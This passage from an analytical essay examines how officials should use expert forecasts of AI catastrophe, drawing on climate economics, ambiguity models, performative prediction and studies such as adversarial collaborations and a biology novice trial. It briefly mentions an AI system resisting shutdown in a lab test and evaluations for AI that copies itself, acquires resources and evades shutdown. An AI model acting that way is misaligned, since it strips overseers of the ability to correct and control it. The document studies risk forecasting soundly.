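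r = q r₁ + (1 − q) r₀

Even if she knows that r is 12 per cent and q is 0.9, she has one equation and two unknowns. The risk with regulation must lie between about 2 and 13 per cent, but the risk without it could be anything from 0 to 100. An expert who is sure that an unregulated world is doomed can still report a low overall risk if she is also fairly sure that governments will regulate.

Reported risk can also fall when the hazard has not changed, and some concerned forecasters lowered their estimates after policymakers took notice. If the expert who reported 20 per cent becomes 90 per cent confident of regulation, her estimate drops to 12 per cent. A government that took the drop as evidence that AI was safer than it had thought might then cancel the regulation on which the lower estimate depended.

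### Asking about each policy separately

The obvious remedy is to ask for a *conditional forecast*, a probability that assumes a stated policy or event occurs. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. It asked them for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert forecast was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent assuming that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

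The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also reports that the forecast fell to 0.4 per cent with safeguards, but this figure belongs to a different scenario from the 1.5 per cent. In that scenario, AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and the median expert's forecast is 1.25 per cent. It drops to 0.4 per cent if AI companies protect their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get round a model's refusals) and the law makes suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute's memo of the same title adds that the package also requires the most advanced models to be proprietary. The safeguards therefore remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline in the influenza scenario, but the 0.4 per cent does not show how much they would reduce the 1.5 per cent.

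For an official, the fall from 1.25 to 0.4 is the useful comparison, because the two forecasts differ only in policies that governments and companies could adopt. The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 follows a change in what AI can do, so she can learn from it how the danger might grow, but not how much any particular measure would reduce it.

AI has since met the condition behind the 1.5 per cent. OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists by April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The median expert's answer would now seem to imply a risk of about 1.5 per cent. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median was again 0.3 per cent. It fell to 0.2 per cent after the respondents learned that novices with AI had done no better in a laboratory trial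 than novices with only the internet. The mix of respondents was different and the question was slightly broader, since it also counted an outbreak costing $1 trillion, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, an official should be wary of assuming that a conditional forecast shows what experts will believe once the condition is met.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about policy more directly and across a much wider field. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts judged how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by 2030. For each risk in their own field, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible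 to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

The chance of catastrophe from each of 24 risks was estimated under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The average estimate exceeded 10 per cent for 18 of the risks under business as usual and for five with mitigations. Even with mitigations, it stayed above 5 per cent for all 24.

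| Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

A planner who used the business-as-usual column for both policies would miss a fall of roughly half in most of these risks. The table therefore improves on a single headline number, but she could not treat the difference between the columns as the effect of any actual law. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, acknowledge that experts may have pictured different packages, and did not ask which measures would work. They also specified cost-effective efforts, which by definition do some good. It is therefore unsurprising that expected severity fell for every risk, and the fall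 is weak evidence that experts agree on whether a specific restriction would raise or lower risk. The largest falls came among risks with high figures under business as usual, perhaps partly because those had more room to fall.

The published averages also combine the experts' answers, but an economist building a set of priors would need each expert's pair of answers. Saeri and colleagues have released their data, so she could try to build the set, although the number of experts rating each risk varies from 34 to 163.

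### Climate risks that depend on emissions

Climate economics contains endogenous risks of its own. A tipping point is a nearly irreversible change in the climate system, such as the loss of a great ice sheet, and further warming makes one more likely. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) represents this with a hazard rate, roughly the chance of tipping in a given year if it has not happened already:

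hₜ = λTₜ

Tₜ is the warming since 2000 and λ is a constant. The study bases λ on assessments of how likely tipping would be by 2100 at different levels of warming. If the temperature rises steadily by T degrees over a century, the yearly hazards add up to 50λT, and the chance of tipping during that century is 1 − e^(−50λT). With λ = 0.00347, one of the study's values, that chance is 50 per cent for 4 °C of warming and 29 per cent for 2 °C. A planner who used 50 per cent for both paths would undervalue emission cuts for the same reason that the AI planner undervalued regulation.

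The remedy is to replace πₘ(s) in the expected-utility formula with πₘ(s | a), the probability of state s if the government adopts policy a. The smooth ambiguity model then works as before, because it requires only an expected utility for each prior under each policy. The second-order weights pₘ can stay the same for every policy, because a licensing rule does not affect which camp is right about AI.

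This step has respectable theory behind it. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rival to Savage's theory, every probability is conditional on the act, so the smoker can use her lifespan after all. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, derives action-dependent subjective probabilities from axioms about choice. Endogenous risk alone is therefore no reason to reject the transfer from climate to AI.

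Economists have even combined it with ambiguity aversion. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, found that possible tipping points raise the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45 per cent in their main simulations. They also found that aversion to ambiguity about where the threshold lies could strengthen or weaken this effect in principle, and that it raised the tax in their model. The increase was small, as Lemoine and Traeger (2016) report in a later paper that separates two channels. Policy changes the probability of tipping, and it also has different effects before and after tipping. A simplified version shows both. Let h(a) be the chance of a disaster under policy a, G(a) the utility if it does not happen and B(a) the utility if it does. A little more policy then changes expected utility by

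EU′ = −h′(G − B) + (1 − h)G′ + hB′

The term −h′(G − B) is the gain from making the disaster less likely, and the other two terms are the effects within each kind of future. Treating h as fixed sets h′ to zero, which in the AI example removes the whole benefit of regulation and leaves only its cost.

The climate case still has an advantage because emissions change the chance of tipping but not λ, which is to tipping what the smoker's propensity is to her lifespan. An analyst can construct an equivalent for AI by defining each state by what would happen under each policy. Two policies give four states: catastrophe either way, catastrophe only without regulation, catastrophe only with it, and safety either way. These states are independent of the policy, as Savage required. If regulation never causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, the two experts' figures imply probabilities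 of 10, 20, 0 and 70 per cent respectively.

The four states are also much less useful than λ. Given λ, an economist can calculate the chance of tipping for any path of temperature. The four states cover only two policies, so they can't be used to assess a third. The encyclopedia entry raises a further difficulty, which is that a modeller must already know which descriptions of the world are independent of her acts. Climate scientists have physical reasons for thinking that a carbon tax does not change climate sensitivity, but nobody has comparable reasons for treating any particular quantity behind AI companies' behaviour as fixed.

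### Ignorance and influence

Economists use the term *moral hazard* when a person can affect the events on which her payoff depends. The usual example is a householder who becomes careless about fire once she is insured. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) imagines a manager who bets on whether a colleague's employee will get a promotion. Her recommendations can move the chance of promotion anywhere between one quarter and three quarters.

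Suppose she can win $100 by betting on the promotion or $100 by betting against it. Each bet is worth $75 to her on average, because she can push the chance in whichever direction pays. Now suppose that she has no influence and simply doesn't know where between one quarter and three quarters the chance lies. Under the maxmin rule each bet is worth only $25. The range of probabilities is the same, but someone with influence uses the best value in it and someone cautious about her ignorance uses the worst:

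influence: v(f) = max over π in Π of E_π[u(f)]

ignorance: v(f) = min over π in Π of E_π[u(f)]

Π is the set of probability distributions, f is the bet, and E_π[u(f)] is its expected utility under distribution π. Baccelli uses this symmetry to dispute the common view that moral hazard cannot fit into Savage's framework. His point is only about describing how people bet, so it does not help a planner who uses the wrong probabilities to decide what to do.

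The symmetry shows how easily an official could misread a statement that the risk from AI is "between 10 and 30 per cent". If camps disagree by that much about what will happen under one policy, the range reflects ignorance, and a maxmin planner should use 30 per cent. But if everyone agrees that regulation would reduce the risk from 30 per cent to 10, the range describes the official's options, and she can get the lower risk by regulating. A range drawn from unconditional forecasts may reflect both ignorance and differences between policies.

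Researchers in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, have a way to keep the two apart. They give the decision-maker a separate set of distributions for each decision and have her guard against the worst one in the set that her decision brings with it:

minₓ max over P in 𝒫(x) of E_P[cost(x)]

Here x is the decision and 𝒫(x) is the set of distributions that might hold under that decision. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) works out five versions of this for different kinds of set. For AI, a camp might put the risk at 8 to 12 per cent with regulation and 20 to 40 per cent without it. A maxmin planner would then compare 12 per cent with 40 per cent, rather than apply 40 per cent to both options.

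Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, tested how much difference this makes. In one problem, a shop sets prices and orders stock, and a higher price reduces demand. Letting the set of distributions depend on the price cut the gap between the shop's planned and actual results by up to 65 per cent on average. In another problem, about where to build service facilities, the same approach lowered costs on new data by up to 7 per cent on average. The calculations took 2 to 25 times as long.

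These results support giving each policy its own set, but the shop has an easier task than the AI official. Rahimian and Mehrotra specify in advance how average demand responds to prices and allow a margin of error. For AI, the camps dispute both the size and the direction of the response, and no government has data comparable to past sales figures from which to estimate them.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

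Publishing a forecast can itself change the risk. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so make itself wrong. Similarly, a traffic service that reports a clear road can fill it with cars. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling, as when a video site predicts that someone will like a video, displays it prominently and so gets her to watch it. A forecast that a rival will soon have powerful AI might work the same way, by persuading a company to speed up.

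In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true even when people react to it. Let R(f) be the risk that results when a forecaster publishes the number f. The forecast is correct if R(f) = f. If R is continuous (has no sudden jumps), at least one such number exists, because an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal.

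The figures from the two-expert example can show this. Suppose that the higher the published forecast, the likelier governments are to regulate, with a probability that rises in a straight line from 0 for a forecast of 0 to 1 for a forecast of 40 per cent. In percentage points, the resulting risk is

R(f) = 30 − f/2

Suppose a forecast of 30 per cent would alarm governments enough to bring the risk down to 15 per cent, while a forecast of 10 per cent would reassure them and leave the risk at 25 per cent. After the higher forecast, critics would say that the forecaster had exaggerated. Only a forecast of 20 per cent would match the risk that results from it.

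Suppose instead that governments regulate if the forecast is 20 per cent or more and otherwise do nothing. A forecast of 20 per cent or more leads to a risk of 10 per cent, and a lower forecast leads to a risk of 30 per cent, so any forecast she publishes will be wrong. Laws and company safety policies often have thresholds like this.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can make reliable forecasts despite such jumps if they choose their forecasts partly at random. Here the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 20 per cent and a number just below it. Governments would regulate half the time, and the average risk would be 20 per cent. But the forecaster has to learn how people respond by publishing many forecasts and observing the results. In Perdomo's theorem, the error shrinks roughly with the square root of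 the number of observations, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many. The method therefore suits a hospital that predicts heart disease in thousands of patients, but is no use for an event that could happen only once.

Perdomo also shows that publishing an accurate forecast can lead to a worse outcome than publishing a false one. If regulation responds gradually to the forecast risk, a forecast of 20 per cent is accurate, but a false forecast of 40 per cent would guarantee regulation and cut the risk to 10 per cent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of influence steering and distinguish it from learning, which improves a prediction under existing conditions. A forecaster who cares about the outcome has a motive to steer, and officials who suspect this will start to discount her forecasts.

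Publishing the conditional forecasts avoids most of this trouble. The forecast "ten per cent with regulation and 30 without" remains correct whichever policy governments adopt after reading it. It becomes wrong only if publication changes behaviour in some other way, for instance if laboratories that read the 30 per cent figure test their systems more carefully even without a law. Perdomo counts climate forecasts among those that change what they predict, since they influence policy and so the weather. Here too climate scientists have the simpler problem, because publishing an estimate of climate sensitivity may change emissions but cannot change the sensitivity.

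### Rivals, and what a condition implies

A forecast for a world "with strong regulation" still averages over what everyone else does. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the summary page of the Delphi study, points out that if one country regulates dangerous AI and others do not, the world might still be at risk. Suppose two experts both think that American regulation would leave a 5 per cent risk if other countries followed and 25 per cent if they raced ahead. One expects the others to follow with probability 0.75, and gives a conditional forecast of 10 per cent. The other puts that probability at 0.25 and says 20. These figures are invented too, and they reproduce the original problem one level down: the experts agree about the hazard and disagree about the response. In general,

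Pₘ(catastrophe | a) = Σ_b Pₘ(b | a) hₘ(a, b)

where b is a possible response by rivals and hₘ(a, b) is the risk, according to camp m, when that response meets policy a.

The official could ask for hₘ(a, b) directly and add a separate forecast of the response, which would show her whether two camps disagree about AI or about China. But the number of questions grows quickly. With two policies and three rivals who may each join or refuse, she needs 16 risk estimates from every camp. Companies also respond. Saeri and colleagues describe a developer that slows down for safety as bearing the competitive disadvantage itself while society gets the benefit, and their experts mentioned race pressures among the causes of the worst risks. A company might also treat better safety tools as permission to move faster, like the householder with fire insurance.

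These questions don't arise in DICE, which optimises a single emissions path for the whole world. No real government controls global emissions, and one country's cuts may encourage or discourage cuts elsewhere. Even so, a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect whoever emits it, so an economist can add up the countries' resulting emissions and put the total into the model. Nobody has a similar total for AI development, where the danger may depend on which laboratory is ahead and how careful it is.

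Conditional forecasts can also mislead because a policy's adoption is evidence about how dangerous AI is. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very or mildly dangerous, and governments usually regulate only when they see alarming signs.

| Invented figures | AI is very dangerous | AI is mildly dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments regulate | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe with regulation | 20% | 5% |
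| Chance of catastrophe without regulation | 40% | 10% |

Regulation halves the risk in both cases. But an expert who hears that governments have regulated will infer that AI is probably very dangerous, and her forecast will be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5, or 18.5 per cent. If she hears that they have not, it will be 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10, or 13 per cent. An official who compared the two forecasts would wrongly conclude that regulation increases the risk. To learn the effect of her own decision, the official has to ask what would happen if she imposed the rule without any new evidence of danger. The risk is then 12.5 per cent with regulation and 25 per cent without it.

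Better questions will remove some apparent disagreements of this kind and may reveal others, including disputes over whether a restriction helps at all. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, even when the scenario was fixed. Whichever policy the official adopts, she will see only what happens under that policy, and nobody will find out whose forecast for the other policy was right.

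## Evidence that could narrow the set

A set of priors need not stay as wide as it was at the start. When new evidence arrives, a decision-maker who uses the smooth ambiguity model can give more weight to the priors that predicted it well and less to the others. Bayes's rule turns the old second-order weights pₘ into new ones:

p′ₘ = pₘ Lₘ(x) / Σₙ pₙ Lₙ(x)

Here x is what she observes, and the *likelihood* Lₘ(x) is the probability of x under prior m. If x had a 60 per cent chance under one prior and a 20 per cent chance under another, observing it triples the odds of the first relative to the second. If it had a 60 per cent chance under both, she learns nothing about which of them is right, however important the event.

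She can use the rule only if people agree on the likelihoods. A climate scientist can calculate them:

Lₘ(x) = Σₛ πₘ(s) f(x | s)

πₘ(s) is the probability that prior m gives to a sensitivity of s, and f(x | s) is the chance of observing x if the sensitivity really is s. The priors differ in π, but one f can serve for all of them, because it comes from physics and from the known errors of the instruments. Nobody has to ask the people behind a distribution what they would have expected.

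An official has to ask each AI camp what it predicts before the event. Suppose an AI system resists shutdown in a laboratory test. Members of the loss-of-control camp may say they expected this. Sceptics may say they did too, because a system trained on human writing will act out a role if the test prompts it to. If both camps are right about what they would have predicted, the result should not change the weight the official gives each one, but nobody can check if neither wrote down a forecast. Better measurement does not remove the difficulty. METR (2025), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, found "significant disagreement" over what measurements of AI's skill at AI research imply.

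The maxmin rule has no weights to adjust. A decision-maker who follows it can update each prior separately, but then a prior that predicted badly stays in the set and may still determine the policy. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2007 that she discard any prior whose likelihood falls below some fraction of the highest likelihood in the set. Their method also requires agreed likelihoods, and she has to choose the fraction.

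### How climate scientists narrowed the range

In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity at between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. In 2013 the IPCC still gave the same range as likely, meaning there was at least a two-in-three chance that it contained the true value. Its 2021 report narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C.

Much of the change came from an assessment that Steven Sherwood and colleagues published in 2020. Instead of weighting the published distributions, which already drew on the temperature record, they started again from three bodies of evidence: the warming since the nineteenth century, the climates of the distant past, and studies of the separate processes, such as changes in clouds, that determine how the planet responds to warming. For every possible sensitivity S, they worked out how likely each body of evidence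 would be, and multiplied the results:

p(S | E₁, E₂, E₃) ∝ p(S) L₁(S) L₂(S) L₃(S)

If three bodies of evidence are each a third as likely at a climate sensitivity of 5 °C as at 3 °C, together they are one twenty-seventh as likely, even though none would rule out 5 °C on its own. Multiplying them is valid only if their errors are roughly independent, which is more plausible for thermometer records, ice-age sediments and satellite observations of clouds than for 20 distributions that reuse the same data.

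The warming record is weaker evidence than it sounds. A simple estimate of sensitivity from it is

S = F × W / (Q − N)

where F is the extra energy from a doubling of carbon dioxide, W is the warming so far, Q is the extra energy from all human influences to date and N is the part of it that is still heating the oceans. With round figures of 3.9 watts per square metre for F, 1 °C for W, 2.2 for Q and 0.6 for N, sensitivity comes out at 2.4 °C. But industrial haze has reflected an uncertain amount of sunlight, so Q could be as low as 1.5 or as high as 2.9, and the answer could be 4.3 or 1.7 °C. Ancient climates help with the high values. If the planet were extremely sensitive, the last ice age should have been colder than the geological evidence indicates. Process studies help with the low values, because satellite observations make it unlikely that clouds strongly counteract warming.

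Scientists also used evidence to reweight whole models. Several models in the sixth round of CMIP had sensitivities above 5 °C, and some of these simulated faster warming in recent decades than thermometers recorded. In 2021 the IPCC for the first time combined the models' temperature projections with observed warming and the new range for sensitivity, instead of taking its projections straight from the spread of the models. This greatly reduced the influence of the "hot" models. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues urged other researchers to stop giving all the models equal weight in averages.

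Later studies have supported both lower and higher estimates. Vincent Cooper and colleagues reinterpreted the ice-age evidence in 2024 and concluded that very high values were less likely than the IPCC had thought. In 2025, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues found that models with low sensitivity poorly reproduce the growing energy imbalance that satellites have measured. That same year, James Hansen and colleagues argued for a value of about 4.5 °C, outside the IPCC's likely range. The IPCC has not yet published its next full assessment, so the 2021 range remains the standard.

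The IPCC's 90 per cent range for climate sensitivity still extends to 5 °C, so it includes the high values that mattered most to Millner and colleagues. Evidence on long-run damage is much poorer, and four decades of research have narrowed the uncertainty about damages much less than the uncertainty about sensitivity. In December 2025 the journal *Nature* retracted a prominent estimate of the cost of warming. Critics had found that excluding Uzbekistan, whose data were faulty, cut the projected loss of world output in 2100 from about 62 to 23 per cent.

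### Twenty-two forecasters look for a test

Nobody has three independent bodies of evidence about an AI catastrophe. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people on both sides what they would count as evidence. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, 2025) describes this adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents try to agree on what would change their minds.

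Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and holding video calls in pairs. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

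The participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median concerned forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the median sceptical forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The debate caused little of this small change. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the response of governments and the public to AI. One of the three went from 60 to 30 per cent.

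Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the groups continued to disagree. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side did, although some participants still complained that their opponents had missed the point. Both groups also thought powerful AI would probably arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant work by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's median of 88 per cent.

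Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement: how long AI will take to far exceed human abilities in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap, because the medians were still 32 and 1 per cent when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years.

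Timing matters more, because evidence that might settle much of the dispute could arrive centuries after an official has to choose a policy. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, and the sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance. An official could take this similarity as a sign that the camps are closer than they seem.

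These forecasts reflected differences that had little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see a dangerous system first.

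### What each side would count as evidence

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will have answers by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about the risk if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated what the participants would think if it did not.

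| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
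| Most people who have studied it closely accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be consistent with one another as one person's would be. They still show that news about alignment research would greatly change the concerned group's forecasts and leave the typical sceptic's unchanged. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. That may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. But such a change of mind gives an official no independent evidence, and if the five alignment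 researchers did become less worried, the groups would disagree about what that meant.

Some questions that often come up in public debate mattered to neither side. The median participant in each group would not change their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4 per cent a year, or if the government required tests before companies could release AI systems.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For 49 of those pairs, more than for any other question, some version of the first question in the table was expected to reduce disagreement the most. The researchers illustrate the calculation with the pair whose result was the median, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, the sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and Yael put it at 22.9 per cent, an initial gap of 22.7 percentage points.

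Blake gave a 15 per cent chance that METR or a similar group would find the dangerous abilities, and Yael gave 31.5 per cent. The geometric mean of their odds, 0.176 and 0.460, is 0.285, which corresponds to a shared probability of 22.17 per cent.

If the finding is made, Blake's forecast rises to 0.22 per cent and Yael's to 30.5, so they end up about 30.3 points apart. Otherwise Blake's falls to 0.196 and Yael's to 19.4, a gap of 19.2. Weighting the two gaps by the shared probability gives

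0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35 per cent. Their measure uses a logarithmic scale, which may explain the small difference.

The best shared crux would therefore be expected to remove little more than one point of a gap of almost 23. A positive finding would widen the gap, because both would become more worried, Yael by far more. The gap would narrow only if several years passed without the finding and Yael became less worried.

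Even the one-point reduction depends on whose probabilities are right. By her own figures, Yael should expect no change in her estimate on average, because 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 is 22.9, which is where she began. The same is true of any coherent forecaster, because someone who expected to lower her estimate next year should lower it now. Blake thinks the reassuring outcome is more likely than Yael does, so by his figures the expected gap falls by almost two points. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't coherently give more than a 10 per cent chance to later putting it at 1 per cent or more.

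An official with both camps in her set could learn more from the METR question than either camp would. The median concerned participant thought a positive finding 25 times as likely as the median sceptic did. If she started by giving the camps equal weight, a positive finding would raise the concerned camp's weight to 96 per cent, and a negative one would lower it to 43 per cent. Her averaged estimate of the risk would move from about 13 per cent to about 24 per cent after a positive finding, or about 10 per cent after a negative one. This assumes that the camp that better forecasts what METR will find by 2030 also better forecasts catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far to trust that inference.

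The study was small, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed. The organisers also did not ask how participants would react if several cruxes came true at once, which might change their views more than any single one would. Still, participants in similar projects on other subjects can be stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer.

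### Scoring earlier forecasts

The institute's larger tournament in 2022 offers a first check on whether good short-run forecasters agree about the long run. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

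Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

| Outcome | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

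The four results are not independent, because one underlying error, expecting language models to improve more slowly than they did, would spoil all four forecasts. Multiplying their likelihood ratios, which would shift the odds about 65 to 1 in favour of the domain experts, therefore overstates the evidence. The results also concern how fast AI improves, whereas much of the sceptics' case is about what happens afterwards, so they don't justify putting nearly all the weight on the domain experts' estimate of a 3 per cent chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and almost none on the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

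Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in some climate technologies. For example, their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk, so the official could not use the scores to choose a camp.

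The lack of a correlation is weak evidence that skill is irrelevant. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so a rule that always predicted no change did better than individual forecasters. Scores on such questions favor people who expect continuity, and are little help in identifying who would foresee a sudden break. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

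Forecasters have revised their views of AI's importance. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts. Ambiguity aversion applies only to that half, because the rest is uncertainty within each expert's own forecast.

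The panel forecast in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The gap between the groups halved, and their distributions are now nearly the same. The median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to the year-end forecast.

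This convergence is real, but it concerns how much AI will matter, not whether people will survive it. The experts' most common choice is still level 8, the level of electricity, which is also the technology Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to. In May and June, both experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI more likely than not by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The experts put the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100, figures that the institute repeats in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These are typical answers, so they would look the same whether or not the camps at either extreme had moved.

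### A trial with 153 novices

Forecasters did move closer together on a narrower question after an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit, tested whether AI could help untrained people do the kind of laboratory work needed to reconstruct a virus. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards. The participants had eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus.

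Only 6.6 per cent of the internet group (about five people) and 5.2 per cent of the AI group (about four) completed all three tasks. The trial found no sign of a large benefit from AI, but with so few people finishing, it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 respondents to predict the outcome. The median forecast was 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group. Superforecasters came closest, with 8 and 16 per cent. The virologists, of whom there were only 17, did worst, with 30 and 40 per cent, perhaps because people who have mastered laboratory skills forget how hard they were to learn.

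Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak fell only slightly, to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. Their forecasts also covered a notably narrower range than before. The trial may not be the only cause, because respondents had seen one another's predictions as well as the result, and people often move towards the group.

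The trial was useful because the forecasters largely agreed on how to read it. Parry and colleagues asked them to estimate the risk of an outbreak given various results from a repeat in 2026. The median estimate was 0.7 per cent if a quarter of the AI group and only 5 per cent of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3 per cent if half of the participants succeeded. Every group of forecasters thought better results for novices meant a higher risk. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about how to read METR's test. Some thought that finding dangerous abilities would mean less time to prepare, while others were reassured that evaluators would have caught the problem by 2030.

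### What a trial can settle

The novice trial worked because it tested something people can do many times. Active Site could compare two groups, count successes and repeat the experiment with better models. Other disputes between the camps can be tested in the same way. Cotra and Narayanan disagree about whether AI can transfer what it learns from plentiful data to unfamiliar work inside organisations. Researchers could test this by giving the same unfamiliar jobs to systems with different training. They could also test, at least on current systems, whether a method for supervising AI still works when the system is better at the task than its supervisor.

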